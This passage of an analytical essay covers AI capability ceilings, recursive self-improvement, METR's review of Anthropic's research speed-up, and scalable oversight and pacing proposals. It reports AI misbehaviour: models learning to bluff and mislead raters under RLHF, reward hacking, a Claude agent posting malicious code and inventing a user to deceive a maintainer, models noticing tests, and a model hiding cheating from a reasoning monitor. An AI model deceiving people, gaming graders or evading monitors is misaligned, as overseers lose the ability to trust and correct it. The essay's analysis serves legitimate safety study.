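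A ceiling would help with another hope in that essay, which is to use deliberately limited AI. For example, a developer could train a model to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. Karnofsky thinks such systems might do a lot of useful safety research, but that systems without these limits would eventually be more powerful, so a competitor could get ahead by dropping the limits. If deep learning itself had a ceiling, the competitor would have less to gain.

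How much a plateau helps depends on how people use the extra time. Governments and companies that took the plateau as proof that the danger had passed would probably cut the research that makes that time valuable. Some of what researchers learned about language models also might not apply to whatever replaced them.

### What the argument is worth in numbers

Even someone who accepts most of the argument for safety has to allow for the chance that there is no ceiling. Let *q* be the probability of a ceiling, *r*₁ the risk of catastrophe with one, and *r*₂ the risk without one:

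total risk = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% without a ceiling and 1% with one, and that there is a 30% chance of a ceiling. The total risk is then (0.3 × 1%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 7.3%. This is only about a quarter lower than 10%, even though a ceiling would cut the risk tenfold, because most of the risk comes from the case without a ceiling.

| Probability of a ceiling | Ceiling removes all the risk | Ceiling cuts it to 1% | Ceiling cuts it to 5% |
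|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

With the middle column's assumption, you would have to be 89% sure of a lasting ceiling to bring the total down to 2%. If there is a 30% chance that language models have a ceiling, but half the time a successor gets past it before anyone is ready, the chance of a lasting ceiling is only 15% and the total is about 8.7%.

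By the same calculation, a possible ceiling makes safety work less valuable. A research programme that removes a fifth of the risk with or without a ceiling would reduce the total risk by 2 percentage points if there were no chance of a ceiling, and by 1.46 points if the chance were 30%. A 30% chance of a ceiling therefore makes the programme worth 73% as much. That might justify dropping a project that was barely worth doing, but not abandoning safety work altogether.

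Whether there is a ceiling may affect which projects to choose. Better security, safeguards against misuse and close monitoring of agents would all be useful with today's models, so they are worth doing either way. Methods for supervising systems much cleverer than their supervisors would be useful mainly if there is no ceiling. A ceiling would leave years to develop them, but it makes sense to start before anyone knows whether there is one, because otherwise there may be very little time when they are needed.

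## Without a ceiling: AI that speeds up AI research

How little time there might be depends on what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

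People now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The machines could keep getting better at research while their progress slowed.

### A model of the loop

A simple model describes this race with one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when an AI model needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Cumulative effort is all the work that has gone into software so far.

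Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months:

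| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 years |

With *r* at 1.2, doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, which no real process can achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. If each trip needed a three-month training run, for example, progress would stop accelerating once a doubling took three months. But with *r* at 1.2, that would be the 13th doubling, and efficiency would already have risen about 4,000-fold.

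### How strong the loop is

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range covers every row of the table.

Efficiency is much easier to measure than research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But companies rarely publish how many people work on algorithms or how many chips their experiments use. The numbers of people and chips have grown together, so it's hard to tell which produced the progress. All the historical data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

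Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the loop today, while people still do part of the work. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over 14 points, roughly a year of progress on the index, 9% per point compounds to make research 3.3 times as productive, while meeting the 15% threshold would require a sevenfold increase.

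The return per point has been rising, though, and in a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They list several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which is the strength of the feedback for today's mixture of people and AI, as *r* is for AI alone. Feedback of that strength can't cause runaway growth, but each unit of progress still brings another 0.6, which brings another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If the supply of people and chips kept growing as before, software would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as it would without the feedback, and then hold that pace.

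Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, draws on the same model but is more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

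### What AI already does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The company also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

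That task has a fixed goal and a clock to measure success. Deciding what to try is harder, and Anthropic thinks people are still better at it. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what to do next. Claude's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the sample included only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, and the judge was another copy of Claude.

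These figures don't measure how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, tried to do that.

### METR's assessment

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team used about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The scores covered unreleased models, but METR didn't try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

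Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarized this in one line as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, leaving out that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

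When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

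METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be going at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI adds the other 0.8. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

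Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

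So outsiders can examine and debate the 1.9, but they have to take METR's word for most of the rest, including the 80%, on which the case for a feedback loop largely depends.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI's own work be a plausible reason for the speedup.

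In August Anthropic's public risk report put the research speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave this with less confidence. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

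When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and the company hasn't released most of the evidence needed to check it.

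### Why twice the pace might mean ten times the work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She argues that if Anthropic's progress has doubled, its researchers must have sped up by much more.

Part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, which haven't been growing any faster. If they supply half of it and better software the other half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Better software takes experiments as well as ideas. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates about four to nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

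Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12-fold, in informal Slack polls where they voted with emoji, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Before any allowance for harder ideas, the same calculation gives 2.6 times the labour at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, and 25 times at the high end, 3.

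She writes that if the acceleration compounds, with better models helping researchers build still better ones sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

But her own figure suggests a weaker loop than that. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If labour rose tenfold over those 29 points, each point added about 8%, close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues found and well short of their 15%. A loop of strength 0.6 would eventually make software improve 2.5 times as fast, which is about what Cotra thinks has happened. METR's doubling is therefore roughly what we would expect from a loop that is too weak to run away. A doubling of the pace isn't by itself a sign of an explosion, though all these numbers are uncertain and the loop may be getting stronger.

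### A gain that comes only once

nostalgebraist, who thinks Anthropic is only now getting OpenAI's 2024 gain from reinforcement learning, has a good argument against crediting AI's help. If coding agents had doubled the pace on top of that gain, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet.

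METR's data on unreleased models count against a single jump in scores, since the scores kept rising quickly afterwards. But nostalgebraist also expects a lasting change, from one straight line to a steeper one. We can tell the explanations apart by looking for a second bend. OpenAI has had good coding agents too, but its scores on the capability indexes show no second bend in early 2026. Its loss curve does show one, though catching up probably explains most of it.

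METR's reasons for crediting AI may answer this objection, but they have been redacted. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious possibility, especially for late 2025, when METR thinks other factors played a large part.

### Davidson's three steps

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks each gain in capability supplies much more labour than he had expected, and that effort improves models a bit more than he had expected. He has changed his mind only slightly about how much labour adds to total effort when chips are limited.

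If AI supplied little extra labour, something else must explain why the models improved faster. Unless hiring or experimental computing also surged, each unit of effort must now produce more. nostalgebraist offers an explanation of this kind, in which reinforcement learning made progress easier without anyone working faster.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". He also expects progress to get much faster once AI does all the research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that.

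| | Where the speed-up came from | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Mostly AI, multiplying researchers' work about tenfold | Further acceleration, perhaps very soon |
| Davidson | Probably mostly AI | Faster progress, with or without an explosion |
| nostalgebraist | Reinforcement learning, later than at OpenAI | A steady pace at the new rate |
| Naam | Wrote before METR's report | Very rapid progress, but no runaway |

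In September Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration. A doubling at one company doesn't contradict that view, though he warned that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. Others had underestimated this change, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

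### Experiments need chips

The main reason to expect the loop to slow down and stop is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. A million AI researchers could come up with a million ideas for training better models, but they would have to test them, and each test uses chips. If chips are scarce, most of the researchers will have to wait to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. When σ is zero, they can't make up for it at all. With the chips fixed and the two inputs starting out equally important, research speeds up by

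((1 + *L*^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and *L* is the multiple of research labour. At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *L*, which is Cotra's assumption.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Most that labour alone can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
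| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw computing power, they got a σ of 2.58. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of them per employee, as expected if chips can replace staff.

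When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cost of those experiments had risen faster than wages because the leading models kept growing. So with the same data, σ falls in either the top or bottom row, depending on what counts as an experiment.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious which version is right.

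They show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips could happen only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could also cause one. They consider that implausible.

METR's findings narrow down σ a little. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and if AI's labour was the cause, σ can't be zero. If software is arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra estimates, σ = 0.5 is also too low, at least if labour and chips are equally important. σ = 0.8 would fit, but then a thousand times the labour would speed research up only about eightfold. Davidson finds views of that kind, in which chips cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, more plausible than the extreme one.

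Even ruling out σ = 0 depends on things outsiders can't check. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but the number of chips used for experiments may have grown faster. And if nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, the speed-up shows little about what extra labour can do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and the finding covers only one year. Some algorithms may help only in much larger models, in which case software progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

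A strong loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that AI research depends on from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Writing faster training code has a clear measure of success, so AI could improve quickly at it but slowly at running a hospital. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and doesn't measure how far the same speed-up extends to other work.

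## Without a ceiling: supervising stronger models and agreeing to limits

If AI research speeds up, people will have less time to learn how to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Training a model to behave well depends on a person or a program distinguishing good work from bad. When no program can check the work, people have to judge it themselves, and that gets harder as the model improves.

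### Rewarding what looks right

Much of a chatbot's helpfulness comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* describes the reward model as a copy of people's taste that has no access to the right answers. In an OpenAI study from 2022, two raters picked the same answer only about 73% of the time.

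Mistakes that raters consistently miss do more harm than random disagreement, which cancels out over many ratings. Suppose a rater approves every correct answer but catches only some of the errors in confident, well-written answers. An honest model solves 60% of a set of hard problems and gets no credit for admitting it is stuck on the rest. A bluffing model solves only 50% but always writes a confident answer.

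| Errors the rater catches | Honest model's approval rate | Bluffing model's approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% |

Training makes whatever scores well more likely, so it favours bluffing once the rater catches fewer than 80% of the errors. This can happen without the model or anyone else intending it. Raters catch fewer errors on harder problems, so training favours bluffing most on the work where mistakes matter most.

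In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. RLHF made the model no better at either task, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

A program can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described this problem in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Anyone watching could see what had gone wrong, but people might not recognize a similar failure in a model that surpasses the experts.

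This doesn't happen the moment a model passes the human level, because checking is often easier than doing. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have found, and the proof assistant Lean can check proofs that nobody can follow. The danger is greatest for work like a long-term strategy or a safety plan, where even experts find it hard to judge the result.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and anyone who objected would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

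Christiano's argument starts from the problem with ratings. He and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano's example was the UK security test in July, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and then invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. He added that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

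The July incident is good evidence that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence about the odds of a takeover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, on a podcast the following week, put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano's numbers are judgements, not calculations that others can check. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

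According to Patel's (2026) summary of Christiano's view in *Paul Christiano*, better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves, but people would then have to judge whether it was any good, which is the original problem of supervising stronger models.

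### A small model supervising a larger one

In 2023 nobody had a model that surpassed people at most things. So in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model.

They trained the small model on a task and had it answer new questions, getting some wrong. They then trained the large model on those flawed answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. The measure they used was

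performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

where "student" is the score of the large model trained on flawed answers and "best" is the score of the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the best copy 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. A student that merely copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

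When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that let GPT-4 stick to its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Apparently GPT-4 could already do the tasks, and the weaker model's flawed answers were enough to show it which task to do.

Results were poorer on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. It rarely recovered more than 20% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task RLHF depends on.

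The experiment also differs from the real problem in ways that probably make the results look better than they should. The large model was trained on plenty of human text about these tasks, but nobody has written about work that is beyond people. A model trained on so much human writing may also copy our mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. Nobody could calculate the gap recovered for a superhuman model, because that requires training a copy on correct answers, and nobody would have those answers.

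### What newer work on supervision has added

Since then, developers have put more effort into monitoring models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the model's actions. So a weaker model can supervise a stronger one whose reasoning it can read. But when the team penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

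OpenAI's rule has therefore been to leave the reasoning itself out of training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that this method of monitoring was nevertheless becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

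In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how supervision fails as the gap between supervisor and model grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side supervised the other, then estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to take about 91% of the points. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate, but only 10% when the task was to find a flaw hidden in code. These are toy games, and the numbers shouldn't be applied to real systems, but even 52% is far too low to rely on.

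Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it tries harder to do what people would consider right, but that current training methods are brittle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules they had been taught in different settings. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

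### Limits on pretraining loss

Two months later, Pachocki proposed a way to slow down. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

There are good reasons to include loss. If better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning, loss tracks one thing that makes monitoring harder. It also captures improvements in method, which a limit on computing power would miss. At the rate of improvement Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a fixed limit on computing power would each year allow a training run equivalent to one 2.5 times larger than the year before. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to computing power for this reason, but doubts it is exactly the right measure.

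Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December but raised several objections. One is that each company measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.70 at OpenAI would mean something different at Anthropic. This looks like the easiest objection to fix, because an outside body could keep a secret collection of text, test every company's models on it and divide the total loss by the number of characters, so the choice of tokenizer wouldn't matter.

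Cheating is harder to deal with. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. For example, it might keep some code out of pretraining and add it later.

Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网 notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index. Ivanov estimates that limiting loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had seen the same weakness in the AI laws governments were then preparing, which were largely based on the assumption that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs.

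Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The table of honest and bluffing models shows why he could be right. Pretraining only teaches a model to match text, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets past the grader. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore produce models that are just as capable but behave worse. Lorica also reports Kaplan's worry that companies would use the wait to find better ways to train, so progress might jump when the limit ended.

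Kaplan would track pretraining loss, the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is a better set of measures, because a company that shifted its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would still see its overall score rise. But it is harder to turn into a rule. Somebody has to choose the tests, and models that notice they are being tested may hold back. Developers also have to wait until a model is finished to measure its overall ability, whereas they can watch the loss during pretraining.

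The two proposals are closer than they look in the exchange, because Pachocki wrote of "other measurements" from the start. Enforcement is the bigger gap in both, and Kahn (2026) calls it a conundrum in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

### What companies have done so far

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside verifier, so for now readers have only OpenAI's word that the pause happened.

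OpenAI has published more about two earlier restrictions. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training, and reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks. On 7 August, it moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Astra-class models' use of chips fell 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%.

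The August restriction was meant to contain one model, so it didn't fail. But a company that restricts one kind of work still has the chips and will use them for other work.

That is an argument for limiting how companies use their chips overall. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In one example, the share of computing used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the rest goes to serving customers.

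A limit on the share would need regular tightening. If a company's chips grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, 20% of its new total would equal 66% of the old one after about 16 months. Companies would also be under constant pressure to relabel restricted work as permitted. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as restricted than let restricted work through. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic scheme isn't robust enough against companies that want to cheat, though they think further checks could keep the error to about 6%.

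Here is who would check each proposal:

| Proposal from | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss, along with other measurements | Auditors, governments or international bodies, according to his September essay on safety standards |
| Kaplan | Progress on several measures together | Evaluators working inside the companies, and independent testers |
| Dean and Larsen | The share of chips spent on making models more capable | An outside auditor with access to the logs |

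METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of such inspections. Anthropic gave METR access but dropped the planned check on its computing power and redacted most of the best evidence. A company that can restrict an inspector in this way can't show its rivals that it is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would need a right of access that the company can't withdraw during the inspection.

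### The case against limits

Slowing down would delay the new treatments and cheaper goods that AI may bring, and people who die in the meantime would get neither. About 60 million of the world's little over 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. That reduction is small compared with Christiano's estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a thousand would never accept the trade.

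The sum also assumes that delay lowers the risk, which it might not. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that a company slowing down alone could hand control of the technology to a competitor that doesn't. This is a strong argument against acting alone and a reason to want an agreement, but it also counts against an agreement if an important competitor would refuse to join or would cheat.

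Theft makes that worse, because if American companies slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal their methods and carry on. Constantin reports that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect them, which he estimates would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view.

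Pachocki sees defence as the strongest reason to continue. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and the best available ones can find security holes before attackers do. A limit that applied to everyone would stop defenders too, while anyone who ignored it would keep improving their attacks. He also warns against using this argument to excuse recklessness. A limit on training new models need not stop anyone from using existing ones for defence.

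Narayanan and Kapoor object to restriction more generally. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that limits on who may build powerful AI are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. Such limits would also leave a few companies in control, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer to make society more resilient, meaning better able to prevent harm, absorb it and recover. That includes fixing software faster, protecting against engineered diseases whoever makes them, and giving AI systems only the access they need.

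OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* makes a similar comparison with the internet, which no single policy or company made safe. Encryption, monitoring and emergency response teams provided much of the protection, but they didn't eliminate the risk. Measures like these help against both misuse and misbehaving models, and they don't require competitors to trust one another. They would be worth having even if every company signed an agreement.

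Resilience works best when each harm is small enough to learn from, as with most computer viruses. This was true of the attack on Hugging Face and of the UK incident, where a person noticed in time. Resilience offers much less against a takeover as Christiano defines it, because by then nobody would be able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI spreads into important work slowly enough for people to keep control of it. But AI companies already use their own models for important work, years before a hospital or a power company would, and a loss of control would probably start in those companies.
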